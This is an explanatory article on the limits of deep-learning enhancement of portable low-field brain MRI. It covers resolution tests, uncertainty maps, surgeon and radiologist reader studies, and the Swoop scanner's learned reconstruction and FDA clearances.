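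The correlation usually falls as the waves get finer, so researchers need a rule for where to stop. Khole and colleagues used the half-bit threshold, which for a shell of n waves is

T = (0.2071 + 1.9102/√n) / (1.2071 + 0.9102/√n).

The threshold is 0.31 for a shell of 100 waves and 0.18 for one of 20,000. It is higher for small shells because a few waves can more easily match by chance. Van Heel and Schatz (2020), in *Information*, describe it as the point up to which there is enough data for a reliable interpretation. They also warn that these correlations are not themselves amounts of information.

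That warning applies here because Khole and colleagues compared two scanners with different contrast, whereas in electron microscopy the two images usually come from two halves of the same data. "Half a bit" is therefore best read as the name of a convention. A correlation of 0.18 is also low, since one image then accounts for only about 3% (0.18²) of the variation in the other at that scale.

The cutoff frequency, k, can be expressed as a length in two ways. The full period, 1/k, is the width of one bright band plus the dark band next to it. The half-pitch, 1/(2k), is the width of one band, which is the smallest feature at that frequency. A cutoff of 0.158 cycles per millimetre gives a full period of 6.31 mm and a half-pitch of 3.16 mm.

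### The measured limits

The scans came from two public collections of healthy volunteers, one on the research archive Zenodo and the other on OpenNeuro, where Váša and colleagues posted the London scans. Khole and colleagues aligned each pair only by shifting and rotating. Flexible warping could have created a match that wasn't in the original scans.

| Scans | People | Half-pitch (mm) | 95% interval (mm) | Full period (mm) |
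|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo, T1-weighted | 8 | 3.16 | 2.46–3.61 | 6.31 |
| Zenodo, T2-weighted | 10 | 3.19 | 1.90–3.67 | 6.37 |
| OpenNeuro, T1-weighted | 11 | 4.81 | 3.91–9.38 | 9.63 |

At finer scales than these, a person's two scans matched little better than scans of two different people.

The limit also depends on direction. On the Zenodo T1-weighted scans, it was 3.07 mm within the slice and 5.54 mm across slices. The voxels measured 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 mm, so the finest half-pitch they could represent was 1.6 mm within the slice and 5 mm across slices. The scans came close to their nominal resolution across slices, but within the slice they were only about half as sharp as the voxel size suggests.

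The Zenodo figure is more reliable than the OpenNeuro one. Khole and colleagues tested their method on images from which they had removed all detail below a known size. The method recovered cutoffs between 3 and 6 mm (full period) to within 7.5%, but it was less accurate at 8 mm, and the OpenNeuro result is larger than that. The OpenNeuro result also depends heavily on how the scans are aligned. A different alignment, which worked better for two of the volunteers, gave a meaningless median limit of 158 mm for the group.

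These limits are averages over the whole brain. A scan can record finer detail about the person where two tissues differ strongly in brightness, as at the edge of a ventricle. In one volunteer, the whole-brain limit was a full period of 6.9 mm, but a more local comparison found information about the person down to 5.0 mm. Spotting a lesion is a different task, though the smallest lesions that readers found on portable scans averaged 5.7 mm, well above the Zenodo half-pitch.

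### Simulated scans keep detail that real ones lose

Many enhancement models, like ULF-Synth, learn from simulated low-field scans. Khole and colleagues tested how realistic such scans are. They filtered the 3-tesla scans to remove every spatial frequency too fine for the Swoop's voxels, then added enough noise to match the signal-to-noise ratio of the real portable scans.

On the Zenodo T1-weighted scans, the simulated versions matched the originals down to a half-pitch of about 2.0 mm, while the real portable scans matched them only down to 3.16 mm, a gap of 1.16 mm. Two other common ways of degrading the scans, resampling and blurring, gave gaps of 0.92 and 0.94 mm. On OpenNeuro the gap was 3.1 mm, but the alignment problem that affects the limit there also affects the gap.

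Contrast explains some of the gap in the Zenodo result. The simulated scans had kept the contrast of a 3-tesla scanner, and when the researchers gave each tissue the brightness it has at 64 millitesla, the gap shrank to 0.91 mm, though it remained positive in all eight people. Head movement, distortion and the scanner's own image processing are other plausible causes, since the simulation includes none of them. Misalignment is probably not a cause, because shifting a scan by a millimetre changed the limit by only 0.24 mm.

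A gap of even a millimetre makes a large difference, because the number of waves in a 3D image grows with the cube of the highest frequency. If the limit were the same in every direction, the simulated scans would match the original over about four times as many waves as the real scans do (6.31/3.99, cubed).

In simulated scans, faint structure with a period between 4.0 and 6.3 mm comes largely from the person's anatomy, so a network trained on them learns to sharpen it. In a real Swoop scan, faint structure of that size is mostly noise, and the same network may sharpen it into folds that aren't there. A test on simulated pairs wouldn't reveal this problem, because the structure being sharpened there is largely real. ULF-Synth could have this problem, since its developers didn't check their simulation against real scans. Models that train on a wide range of resolutions, as SynthSR does, should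 be less prone to it, because some of their training images are at least as coarse as a real portable scan.

### The stranger test

People's brains look much alike, so an enhanced image will resemble the patient's 3-tesla scan even if the model has generated a typical brain. Khole and colleagues therefore compared each output with two 3-tesla scans, one of the same person and one of someone else. If the output matches both equally well, it contains nothing specific to that person.

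They repeated the comparison at 13 scales, from a full period of 32 mm down to 2 mm. At each scale, they filtered the images to keep only structure of about that size and calculated both correlations. An output that correlated at 0.40 with the person's own scan and 0.15 with the stranger's would contain something about the person at that scale, but one with correlations of 0.12 and 0.10 would not. The test result is the coarsest scale at which the correlation with the person's own scan is no more than 0.05 higher than the correlation with the stranger's, provided this is also true at the next finer scale. Smaller numbers are better, and 24 mm is the worst possible result.

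To check the test, they made composite images with the coarse structure of one person and the fine detail of another. The test placed the switch between the two people either at the right scale or at a slightly finer one. Its errors therefore made the models appear to have slightly more genuine detail than they did.

Khole and colleagues applied the test to diffusion models that they had trained on real pairs from each collection, using the method Res-SRDiff, and to the public version of SynthSR. They also applied it to the raw portable scan. A, B, C and D are the four people they had kept out of training, A and B from Zenodo and C and D from OpenNeuro. All figures are full periods in millimetres:

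| Person | Whole-brain limit | Raw portable scan | Diffusion model | SynthSR | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.9 | 5.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 | Yes |
| B | 14.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | No |
| C | 10.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Yes |
| D | 21.6 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | No |

A's raw scan matched A's own brain better than the stranger's down to 5 mm, but the diffusion model's output stopped doing so at 16 mm. Between 32 and 8 mm, the output also matched A's 3-tesla scan less well than the raw scan did. The model had lost information in the raw scan and replaced it with plausible detail. SynthSR did slightly better but still fell well short of the raw scan.

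On the OpenNeuro scans, the models recovered real anatomy. For C, both models preserved structure about the size of the ventricles, down to 6 mm, the same as the raw scan. For D, the diffusion model preserved structure one step finer than the raw scan did, which Khole and colleagues attribute to noise removal. SynthSR's 10 mm for D is an artifact of the scoring. At the scales in question, its output was unrelated to D's brain but correlated slightly negatively with the stranger's brain, which gave D the higher score. With negative correlations set to zero, the figure is 16 mm.

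These successes also show that the test can detect genuine detail. But at finer scales, no output resembled the person scanned more than it resembled the stranger. PSNR barely reflected the difference, with the average of the diffusion model's samples scoring within 1.4 dB of the raw scan in all four people.

Poor alignment is unlikely to explain the failures. After a 1 mm shift, a true 3-tesla scan still correlated with the original at 0.70 or more at scales from 6 to 24 mm, while the outputs for A and B correlated with the true scans at 0.12 or less at the scales where they failed. At scales of 3 mm and below, a 1 mm shift is enough to make the correlation poor, so the results there mean little.

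### How far the four cases reach

Four people is a very small sample, and only A and C passed all of the study's checks. C passed the check for whether a person's scan is typical of its collection only because the researchers used one alignment for C and another for the collection. When they used the same alignment for both, C failed with either one. B's raw scan barely distinguished B from the stranger, so B's results provide little evidence about the models.

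The study covered 24 trained networks of five designs, but the stranger test worked for only four, all diffusion models using T1-weighted scans. For the other 20, the scans were too distorted, too poorly aligned or too unlike the rest of their collection. By a rough measure of sharpness, all 24 networks produced detail finer than their input could support. The sharpness measure doesn't show that the detail was wrong in the 20 networks the researchers couldn't test.

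The two diffusion models may also have been weak. The Zenodo model was trained on eight people and the OpenNeuro model on 21, which could be why the Zenodo model removed structure that was clearly in the scan. A model trained on hundreds of pairs might preserve it. However, the researchers chose the final version of each network by its PSNR on the same held-out people, which should have made the outputs match those people better.

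Khole and colleagues tested the standard version of SynthSR, which takes a single scan. They couldn't test the original LF-SynthSR, which starts with more information about the patient, because it also needs a T2-weighted scan, and the four people didn't have one.

They also state that their results don't challenge brain volumetry. A volume is a total over a whole structure, so small errors along its border partly cancel. A model can measure the ventricles well even if none of the cortical folds it produces are based on the patient's scan.

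### Why uncertainty maps miss invented detail

One safeguard is to mark where a diffusion model's samples disagree. Khole and colleagues drew 50 samples per person and calculated the variance at each voxel.

Variance on the resulting map tended to be higher where errors were larger. For detail with a period under 4 mm, a voxel from the tenth with the largest errors had a higher variance than a voxel from the rest 77% of the time, compared with 50% for an uninformative map.

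The variance map predicted the output's errors nearly as well when they were measured against a different person's scan. Variance correlated with error at 0.39 when the reference was the patient's own 3-tesla scan, and at 0.31 when it was a stranger's. Much of what the map marked was anatomy that is hard to draw in any brain.

In a harsher test, the researchers scored one person's samples as if they belonged to the other, so the output was certain to be wrong. On Zenodo, the map found the worst errors 71% and 72% of the time, about as often as for the right person (71% and 69%). On OpenNeuro, it found them less often, 59% and 41% of the time compared with 79% and 78%. The OpenNeuro map therefore contains something specific to the person, but it was least useful when the whole brain belonged to someone else.

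Variance measures how much a model's answers differ from one another, not how far they are from the truth. On Zenodo, the samples correlated with one another at 0.59 to 0.95 at scales where they resembled the person scanned no more than they resembled a stranger. The model generated the same version of the missing detail nearly every time. On OpenNeuro, the samples correlated at only about 0.15 at fine scales, so their disagreement was at least visible.

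### Thirty-two possible brains from one scan

A model with more training data might give more trustworthy samples. Yeow, Beament and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware 3D Residual Wavelet Diffusion for Ultra Low-Field MRI Super-Resolution*, trained a diffusion model on 1,051 high-field scans, many from older people in Alzheimer's research. They simulated the matching low-field scans, varying contrast, noise and resolution at random.

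A diffusion model for a whole 3D brain normally needs more memory than a single graphics processor has. The researchers therefore used a Haar wavelet transform, which replaces each block of 2 × 2 × 2 voxels with eight numbers, one average and seven differences. The original voxels can be recovered exactly from these numbers, and the model has only an eighth as many positions to process. The model also starts from the portable scan with noise added instead of from pure noise, so it needs only 16 steps. It produces 32 images per scan. Their average is the enhanced image, and their standard deviation at each voxel is the uncertainty map.

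Yeow and colleagues didn't use PSNR or SSIM, because their model imitates the scanners in its training data and not the one that made the reference scan. They compared brain volumes instead, using SynthSeg on every image. SuperSynth in the table is a general-purpose model that gives a single answer. The figures are medians over 18 structures in 19 healthy adults:

| Method | Correlation with 3 T | Dice | Difference in volume |
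|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated portable scan | 0.15 | 0.42 | 43.1% |
| LF-SynthSR | 0.73 | 0.74 | 6.8% |
| SuperSynth | 0.73 | 0.80 | 3.6% |
| Wavelet diffusion, average image | 0.71 | 0.81 | 4.7% |

The diffusion model measured volumes about as well as SuperSynth and also gave an uncertainty map. Each of its samples looked sharp, but the cortical folds differed from sample to sample. A model that represents its uncertainty accurately should produce this variation where the scan doesn't determine the anatomy, and the variation is consistent with the limits that Khole and colleagues measured.

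Yeow and colleagues point out that high variation on their map marks places the scan leaves uncertain, but low variation doesn't prove that the scan resolved the structure there. If a structure differs by only 2% between people, the samples will differ by about 2% even if the scan records nothing about it. If the hippocampus differs by 9% between people but one patient's samples differ by only 2%, the scan has probably narrowed the range. A useful map would therefore compare the variation between samples with the natural variation between people. Even then, the samples could be too similar, because a network trained on simulated scans may give too much weight to faint structure in a real scan.

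Yeow and colleagues also tested 11 people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. Volumes from the enhanced images correlated with the 3-tesla volumes at 0.81 for the lateral ventricles and 0.73 (interval 0.25 to 0.96) for the hippocampus. They take this as a preliminary sign that the model preserves the shrinkage caused by disease. But the correlations can't rule out that the model makes each brain look closer to average, because they would be the same if it halved every difference between patients.

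### When fine detail follows from coarse structure

Fourier shell correlation compares only waves of the same spacing, so it doesn't measure what the coarse waves in a portable scan might reveal about fine ones. A model that has learned brain anatomy could, in principle, infer the fine waves from the coarse ones.

Because the boundary between brain and fluid is normally sharp, a model can sometimes locate it far more precisely than the voxel size suggests. Suppose brain tissue has a brightness of 100 and fluid 0, and a 5 mm voxel at the edge of a ventricle has a brightness of 60. If the edge is sharp and runs parallel to the slice, the voxel must contain 3 mm of brain and 2 mm of fluid. Noise with a spread of 10 would add an uncertainty of only about 0.5 mm to the edge's position. But if disease has made the tissue at the edge darker, the same reasoning puts the edge in the wrong place.

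The shape of the rest of the brain doesn't determine the position of a small white matter lesion to the millimetre. It may show that the patient is old or has multiple sclerosis, but that only changes how likely a lesion is.

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) express this distinction mathematically in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. If two realistic images both fit a scan, allowing for noise, and differ by a distance d, any single reconstruction must be at least d/2 away from one of them. For example, if a scan fits both tissue of brightness 100 and the same tissue with a lesion of brightness 150, every method risks an error of at least 25. A better network can't lower that minimum without a better scan or knowledge that rules out one of the images.

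The researchers illustrate the point with handwritten digits, which they blurred and shrank from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels. Without noise, a network restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly and added no false detail, even for 1s, 3s and 4s, which were absent from its training data. No two digits in the collection had exactly the same blurred version, so each blurred image matched only one sharp digit. When the researchers added noise, several digits could match the same blurred image, and the network began to add false detail, which increased with the noise.

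Portable scans are noisy, and brains vary in more ways than digits do, so each scan should be consistent with many different brains. The stranger test gives one measure of how many. If a model inferred detail correctly, that detail would match the patient's own 3-tesla scan better than a stranger's, wherever the model got it from. Khole and colleagues found no such detail at fine scales, but the models were trained on only eight or 21 people, so they had little chance to learn to predict fine anatomy from coarse anatomy.

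The stranger test requires a 3-tesla scan of the patient, and a hospital that already had one wouldn't need the enhanced image. The hospital could instead degrade the enhanced image to portable quality and check whether it matches the original portable scan. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes invented detail that contradicts the scan from invented detail that fits the scan but is still wrong. The check can catch only the first kind, and an invented 2 mm lesion would often be of the second kind.

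Experts can't reliably spot invented detail by eye either. When Kim and colleagues asked two experts to mark it in 50 images, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team also inserted false structures into enhanced brain images, and experts who had to pick out the altered images were right 50.5% of the time.

Iagaru and colleagues propose a check for a single suspicious detail. A radiologist who doubts that a small cyst is real would replace it with normal tissue, keeping only the part of the change that the scanner couldn't have detected. If the edited image still looks like a realistic brain without the cyst, the scan can't confirm that the cyst exists. The calculation needs an exact, linear formula for how the scanner turns anatomy into an image. Khole and colleagues had no such formula for low-field MRI, so they measured the limit from pairs of scans.

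## Infant hydrocephalus in Uganda: surgeons judge enhanced images

How much an invented detail matters depends on how a doctor uses the image. In infant hydrocephalus, a surgeon uses it to plan an operation. The brain constantly produces fluid that normally drains away, but in hydrocephalus the fluid builds up inside the skull. An infant's head swells because the skull bones have not yet fused. These infants need surgery to survive. The surgeon either inserts a shunt, a tube that carries the fluid elsewhere in the body, or uses an endoscope to open a new path for it.

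Hydrocephalus affects about 180,000 infants a year in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Assessing the utility of low resolution brain imaging* (Harper, Cherukuri and colleagues, 2021). The most common form there follows an infection, which can leave walls of scar tissue that trap fluid in separate compartments. Surgeons need to know where the fluid lies in relation to the brain and how many compartments hold it, because a shunt in one compartment will not drain a sealed one next to it. They usually don't need to tell grey matter from white matter, the contrast that a weak field reduces most.

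### Two rounds of judging

Harper and colleagues studied how poor an image could be and still be useful to surgeons, and whether deep learning could make the worst images usable. They had no collection of low-field scans of infants with hydrocephalus, so they used CT scans from 90 infants (median age three months) in a trial at the CURE Children's Hospital of Uganda. They took the slice nearest the centre of each scan, using 80 slices to train their networks and 10 to test them.

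The researchers degraded the original 512 × 512 slices by making the pixels coarser, reducing the contrast between brain and fluid, and adding noise. At 128 × 128, each pixel was 1.6 mm wide and the slice was 5 mm thick, the same nominal voxel size as a standard T1-weighted Swoop scan. At 64 × 64, the pixels were 3.2 mm wide. The researchers trained 14 networks to restore the original slices, one for each of seven combinations of noise and contrast at each resolution. They ran the 10 test slices through every network, which gave 140 enhanced images.

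Three paediatric neurosurgeons with long experience of the disease then judged the images. In the first round, each screen showed one enhanced image and three degraded ones, for a total of 420 degraded images. The surgeons marked any image they could use to plan treatment, and nobody told them that some were enhanced. An image counted as useful if all three surgeons marked it, not useful if none did, and uncertain if they were split.

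In the second round, the surgeons saw the enhanced images beside the original CT slices and decided whether the errors were acceptable or would change the treatment. An image remained in the useful category only if all three surgeons accepted it. The researchers classed it as misleading if all three rejected it and as uncertain if the surgeons were split.

| Enhanced images | 128 × 128 | 64 × 64 |
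|---|---|---|
| Useful in the first round | 100% | 97% |
| Still useful after comparison | 39% | 25% |
| Uncertain after comparison | 46% | 65% |
| Misleading after comparison | 16% | 10% |

Fewer of the 64 × 64 images satisfied all three surgeons. A smaller share also counted as misleading, but that doesn't mean these images were safer, because one lenient surgeon was enough to move an image from misleading to uncertain.

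The percentages correspond to the 138 images that all three surgeons accepted in the first round. After seeing the originals, all three still judged 44 images useful, they disagreed on 76, and all three judged 18 misleading. One or two surgeons rejected each disputed image, so the average surgeon rejected between 31% and 50% of the 138 images.

The surgeons often disagreed about which errors mattered. In the second round, pairs of surgeons gave the same verdict on about 58% to 74% of the images, which is an agreement score of 0.15 to 0.48 after correcting for chance. They had agreed almost perfectly about the enhanced images in the first round, but only because nearly all of those images looked good.

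### Why the errors were hard to see

The contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR), the difference in brightness between brain and fluid divided by the spread of the noise, best predicted whether surgeons would find a degraded image useful. Enhancement greatly raised the CNR, in one example from 1 to 8. Based on the higher ratios, the researchers' model predicted that surgeons would find 100% of the enhanced images useful at 128 × 128 and 88% at 64 × 64, close to the first-round results.

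But CNR measures how clearly brain and fluid differ, and an image can have a high CNR even when the border between them is in the wrong place. In an unenhanced image, a border that is hard to locate looks blurry, so the surgeon knows not to trust it. The networks had learned to produce sharp CT slices, and they drew a crisp border whether or not the input showed where it was.

Unacceptable errors became more likely as input contrast fell, so the images that most needed enhancement were also the most likely to contain them afterward. Noise level had no significant effect, although the study tested only seven combinations of noise and contrast and could have missed a modest effect.

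Even a subtle error in an enhanced image can matter. Rounded ventricles are a sign of raised pressure and may mean a child needs surgery. If a network rounds them because most infants in its training data had rounded ventricles, a surgeon could operate unnecessarily. If the network erases a thin wall of tissue, two compartments will look like one.

Harper and colleagues argue that more training data would not fully solve this. A face-recognition program only has to match a face to someone already in its data. Infection and pressure deform each infant's brain differently, so the correct anatomy for a new patient isn't in the training set.

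### The case for using the poor image

In the researchers' model, a 128 × 128 image with a 75% chance of being useful as it is has a 14% risk of becoming misleading if enhanced. Enhancement would therefore appear to be the better choice, with 86 out of 100 such images useful instead of 75, but the 14 failures would look like good images. Surgeons would recognise the 25 failures among unenhanced images and could repeat the scan or send the child for CT.

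How to weigh 25 visible failures against 14 hidden ones depends partly on whether the hospital can get an image another way. Harper and colleagues argue firmly against enhancement. They found no CNR at which the raw image was unlikely to be useful and enhancement was also low in risk. A later conference summary by Harper, Cherukuri and colleagues, *Assessing the utility of low-resolution images for Hydrocephalus treatment planning*, limits this conclusion to "this type of deep learning enhancement".

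However, the surgeons compared only the enhanced images, not the blurred ones, with the originals. A blurred image can also hide a thin wall, and a surgeon might mark it as useful without knowing the wall is there. Some of the 75 useful images in the example could therefore be misleading too, and it's impossible to tell from the study how many.

Real low-field scans may be good enough for this disease without enhancement. A 50-millitesla scan of a volunteer had a CNR of 4, compared with 13 for a 3-tesla scan of the same person, and the model predicted that both would almost certainly be useful. This prediction is only suggestive, because it covers one volunteer and the model was built from CT slices of infants. Diagnostic Imaging's *Low-field MRI Matches Standard-Of-Care Imaging for Hydrocephalus* reports supporting early results from a trial in which low-field scans performed comparably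 to routine CT and MRI for following the condition.

Finding the cause of hydrocephalus is harder than finding the excess fluid. *Case Report* (Groteklaes, Dresbach and colleagues, 2025) describes two newborns in Bonn scanned on a Swoop with linear reconstruction and no learned enhancement. In one boy, repeated ultrasound and two MRI scans before birth had suggested a blocked channel between the ventricles. The Swoop showed a tumour about 1 cm across at the back of the brain, and a 3-tesla scan confirmed it the next day. In the other newborn, a 3-tesla scan had already shown a tumour, and a Swoop scan six days later showed that it had bled and spread. Each session took about 48 minutes, without sedation. The researchers averaged at least two T2-weighted scans, so the improvement in image quality came from longer scanning.

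Two successful cases can't show how often such scans miss a tumour. *Diagnostic performance of ultra-low-field neurological magnetic resonance imaging* (Lockwood and Barrett, 2026) pooled 17 studies of adults and children with various brain conditions, excluding those that used AI to enhance or interpret the images. The Swoop's own reconstruction may still have applied learned processing to some of the scans. Average sensitivity was 90% and specificity 98%, but the studies differed widely in size, patients and quality, so these averages may not hold for any particular disease.

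Lockwood and Barrett found that lesions under 6 mm were a problem, and small structures also matter in hydrocephalus. When something blocks the fluid inside the ventricles, surgeons benefit from high-resolution MRI that shows small webs and membranes, according to Applied Radiology's *imaging of hydrocephalus*. A raw portable scan could show swollen ventricles but miss the membrane blocking the fluid. Enhancement can't reliably show a membrane that the scan missed, so the surgeon would need a better scan.

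### How far the Ugandan result applies

The Ugandan percentages don't measure the error rates of current models or of the Swoop. The 140 enhanced images came from only 10 infants, so the surgeons saw the same few brains many times. The networks dated from 2021, were trained on only 80 slices and processed each slice separately, so they could not follow a wall of tissue from one slice to the next, as a model that processes the whole head can.

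Using CT could have made the task harder than it would be with MRI, because low contrast made enhancement risky and fluid gives the strongest signal in the head on many MRI scans. But the simulation left out distortion, and Khole and colleagues found that real portable scans lose more detail than simulated ones. It isn't clear which way these differences would shift the result overall.

Newer models may do better. Islam and colleagues' SynPoC gave almost the right ventricular volume for a man with hydrocephalus. But total volume doesn't show how many compartments the fluid occupies, which was the surgeons' question.

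The surgeons judged whether an error would alter treatment, which is closer to the clinical question than PSNR is. But they didn't plan any operations, so their judgments don't show how many infants would have had the wrong operation.

### Epilepsy lesions, where comparison raised the scores

In *Evaluation of epilepsy lesion visualisation enhancement in low-field MRI*, Figini, Lin and colleagues (2024) got a different result when radiologists saw enhanced and high-field images together. Working with partners in Ibadan and Ilorin, Nigeria, they studied 12 children with hard-to-treat epilepsy. Each child was scanned at 0.36 tesla, well above the ultra-low-field range, and at 1.5 tesla. A U-Net trained only on healthy brains enhanced the low-field scans. Seven radiologists, who didn't know which scanner had made each image, scored how clearly they could see the lesions and the difference between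 grey and white matter.

In the first experiment, each radiologist saw only one version of each child's scans. Compared with the raw low-field scans, enhancement raised the scores for grey and white matter by 26% on T1-weighted images and 17% on T2-weighted images. But it lowered the scores for lesions by 34% on T1-weighted images, 19% on T2-weighted images and 8% on FLAIR images. In the second experiment, the radiologists saw the raw, enhanced and 1.5-tesla images side by side. The lesion scores for enhanced images rose to 3% above those for raw images on T1-weighted and FLAIR scans. None of the differences between enhanced and raw images was statistically significant.

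Figini and colleagues suggest that radiologists were less confident in the enhanced images when they saw them alone because the images looked unfamiliar. In support of this, the five radiologists who worked mainly with low-field scans scored the enhanced images lower than the two high-field specialists did, even in side-by-side comparisons.

Another possibility is that the 1.5-tesla image showed the radiologists where to look. Similarly, in Bonn, earlier ultrasound examinations had missed both newborns' tumours, but experienced operators found them on ultrasound once MRI had shown their location. Radiologists may therefore easily miss a lesion in an enhanced image if they don't already know where it is, even if they would see it easily once it was pointed out.

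The two studies' results are compatible because Harper and colleagues asked whether the anatomy was accurate enough for treatment, while Figini and colleagues asked how clearly a lesion appeared. An enhanced image could score highly for clarity even if the edge of the lesion were in the wrong place. Most of the abnormalities were also obvious on every version of the image, so Figini and colleagues didn't measure how many lesions radiologists found.

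### Showing readers the truth afterwards

Many evaluations still resemble the first round in Uganda. In *Flexible Multi-Stack Super-Resolution of Clinical Brain MRI Using Hetero-Orientation Variational Encoding*, Muhammad, Garcia-Foncillas Macias and colleagues (2026) asked seven neuroradiologists to compare two methods of enhancing ordinary clinical scans. On 30 cases from Nigeria, the readers preferred the new method for overall quality in 187 of 210 comparisons. Of the study's 44 cases, 37, including all the Nigerian ones, had no high-resolution scan to check against. The readers could look at the original thick-slice scans, but they had to choose one of the two enhanced versions. Their preferences show which method produces better-looking images, but a tumour's edge could be wrong in both.

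The radiologists who approved ULF-Synth's enhanced images of infants had no high-field scans to check against either. Other studies have such scans but use them only to calculate scores. In *Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Field MRI for Multiple Sclerosis Assessment?*, Hall (2025) reports on LowGAN, an adversarial model tested in 63 people with multiple sclerosis who had both 64-millitesla and 3-tesla scans. Enhancement improved the overlap of lesion segmentations, and average cortical volume came within 0.3% of the 3-tesla value. These results don't show whether a neurologist would make the same diagnosis from the enhanced image as from the 3-tesla scan.

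The related field of MRI reconstruction has this problem too. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both an image-quality score and a reader's assessment of the same data. The true number may be higher, because they classified the studies mainly from titles and abstracts.

*Deep Learning Superresolution for 7T Knee MR Imaging* (2026) describes a more informative design. Three radiologists independently checked enhanced knee scans for abnormalities that the model had added or removed. The researchers also compared diagnoses from the enhanced images with those from high-resolution scans and counted the false positives and false negatives.

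For portable brain scans, a reader would first record a diagnosis or surgical plan from the enhanced image, then see the high-field scan and decide whether that plan was still right. The high-field scan has to come second because a reader who has already seen it knows what to look for. Other readers should do the same with the raw portable scan, to show how often surgeons are misled by a poor image without enhancement, which the Ugandan study did not show.

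## Deep-learning reconstruction inside the Swoop scanner

The Swoop scanner's software runs a scan through several neural networks before a radiologist or an outside model receives it. Their training can therefore affect measurements such as brain volume or lesion count, even in a study that uses no enhancement model.

### Learned steps between the coil and the image

The summary that the FDA published when it cleared the current scanner lists three steps that Hyperfine calls "advanced", its label for steps that use deep learning:

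1. Advanced gridding turns the raw measurements into an image.
2. Advanced denoising removes noise from the image.
3. Advanced interpolation fills in extra voxels between the existing ones.

The corrections for distortion and uneven coil sensitivity use conventional software.

Gridding is necessary because a fast Fourier transform requires values at evenly spaced points in k-space, and a scanner's measurements may fall between those points or leave some out. Conventional gridding estimates each value as a fixed weighted average of nearby measurements. This makes the reconstruction linear, so the image of a brain with a lesion equals the image of the brain without it plus the image of the lesion alone. Blur or noise may hide the lesion, but the software can't remove it without changing the rest of the image. A neural network isn't linear, so it can reconstruct the same lesion differently depending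 on what surrounds it.

For diffusion scans, the software also uses FISTA, a conventional method that repeats two steps. It adjusts the image to fit the measurements better, then shrinks small values towards zero on the assumption that they are mostly noise.

A learned reconstruction can use the scanner's raw measurements as a check, which is an advantage over a model that enhances a finished image and doesn't receive those measurements. Shimron, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Low-field MRI*, built a network that works in ten rounds, much like FISTA but with learned filters. After every round except the last, their software replaced the network's values with the scanner's measurements wherever it had them, so in those rounds the network could change only the parts of k-space that the scanner had skipped.

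But the measurements also contain noise, so putting them back restores it. Shimron and colleagues left out this step in the final round so that the network could remove noise freely. On a very noisy scanner, much of the visible improvement has to come from processing that isn't constrained by the measurements. Hyperfine hasn't published the design of its gridding network, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes a similar check. The Swoop's denoising and interpolation come after gridding and work on an image, as enhancement does.

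Shimron and colleagues trained their networks on more than 250,000 brain slices from high-field scanners, after lowering the resolution of the slices and adding noise. They tested the networks on similar data and on scans from a 6.5-millitesla machine. Their ten-round network and a much larger transformer both did better than a hand-designed method and AUTOMAP, a network that learns the whole conversion from k-space to image. The transformer was the most accurate on clean data, but the ten-round network, which has under 100,000 weights compared with the transformer's 8.3 million, performed better in the worst noise.

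Researchers in Hong Kong also used high-field data to train the published reconstruction model for their own 0.055-tesla scanner. A network trained on whole brains can fill in typical anatomy where the measurements are weak.

According to the latest clearance summary from the FDA (2026), Hyperfine's models learn only to remove noise and encoding artefacts, and they train on small patches of MRI scans and of natural images such as photographs. A network trained on small patches has little chance to learn how large a hippocampus normally is or where it belongs. Any bias towards average brain anatomy should therefore be weaker than in SynthSR or WMH-SynthSeg.

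The reconstruction still has to separate faint lesions from noise. In the earlier example, a voxel with a reading of 110 could be healthy tissue with a true brightness of 100 or a thin lesion with a true brightness of 120. A denoiser will weaken some real lesions if it moves all such readings towards 100, and will keep some noise that looks like a lesion if it leaves them unchanged. The 2026 summary also states that the models are "explicitly prevented" from changing features such as pathology, but it gives no mechanism. No method could guarantee this for a lesion that produces the same reading as noise in healthy tissue.

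Hospitals and researchers normally receive only the finished image, in the standard DICOM format, so they can't reprocess the raw data to find out which details depend on the learned steps. One exception is the Bonn team that scanned two newborns, which used linear reconstruction. A smooth finished image also gives a segmentation program less information about how noisy the original measurement was.

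### From Optive AI to cubic voxels

Before 2025, the Swoop used learned gridding for its T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR scans, and learned denoising for every scan type. In May 2025 the FDA cleared an update for the older scanner model that extended learned gridding to diffusion scans and added learned interpolation, according to the FDA's *510(k) Summary* (2025). Hyperfine (2025) named the software Optive AI and described it as the tenth generation.

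Days later, the FDA cleared a redesigned scanner that runs the same software (Hyperfine, 2025). Its opening is 36 inches wide instead of 24, and its gradients are stronger. AuntMinnie's *Hyperfine wins CE Mark, UKCA approval for next-gen Swoop portable MRI* reports that the new scanner also has European and UK approval.

The next two clearances changed what the scanner measures but not its networks. The December 2025 update introduced a diffusion scan that averages signals from several directions, as high-field scanners do, according to Imaging Technology News' *Hyperfine Receives FDA Clearance for Software Update for Portable MRI System* (2025). Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so measuring movement in only one direction can make a healthy fibre bundle look abnormally bright. Averaging reduces this effect, which matters for stroke detection.

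In August 2026 the FDA cleared "isotropic" versions of the T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR scans, with voxels the same length in every direction. In the memory-clinic study, segmentations from custom scans with cubic voxels had already overlapped better with 3-tesla segmentations than those from the usual 5 mm slices. Unlike a better network, new measurements like these can add information about the patient.

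The permitted use has stayed the same throughout. The FDA cleared the Swoop to image the head "where full diagnostic examination is not clinically practical", in patients of any age. A trained physician has to interpret the images, which can then contribute to a diagnosis. In this clearance, the FDA doesn't treat the images as equivalent to those of a hospital scanner.

All these clearances used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Hyperfine compared each of these versions with an earlier Swoop. The company therefore didn't have to show that doctors reach the same diagnosis from a Swoop scan as from a 3-tesla one.

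### Three tests of the learned images

To support the redesigned scanner (file number K250236), Hyperfine tested its learned reconstruction on 313 images from 58 people whose scans it had not used for training. It ran three tests, each comparing learned with linear reconstruction.

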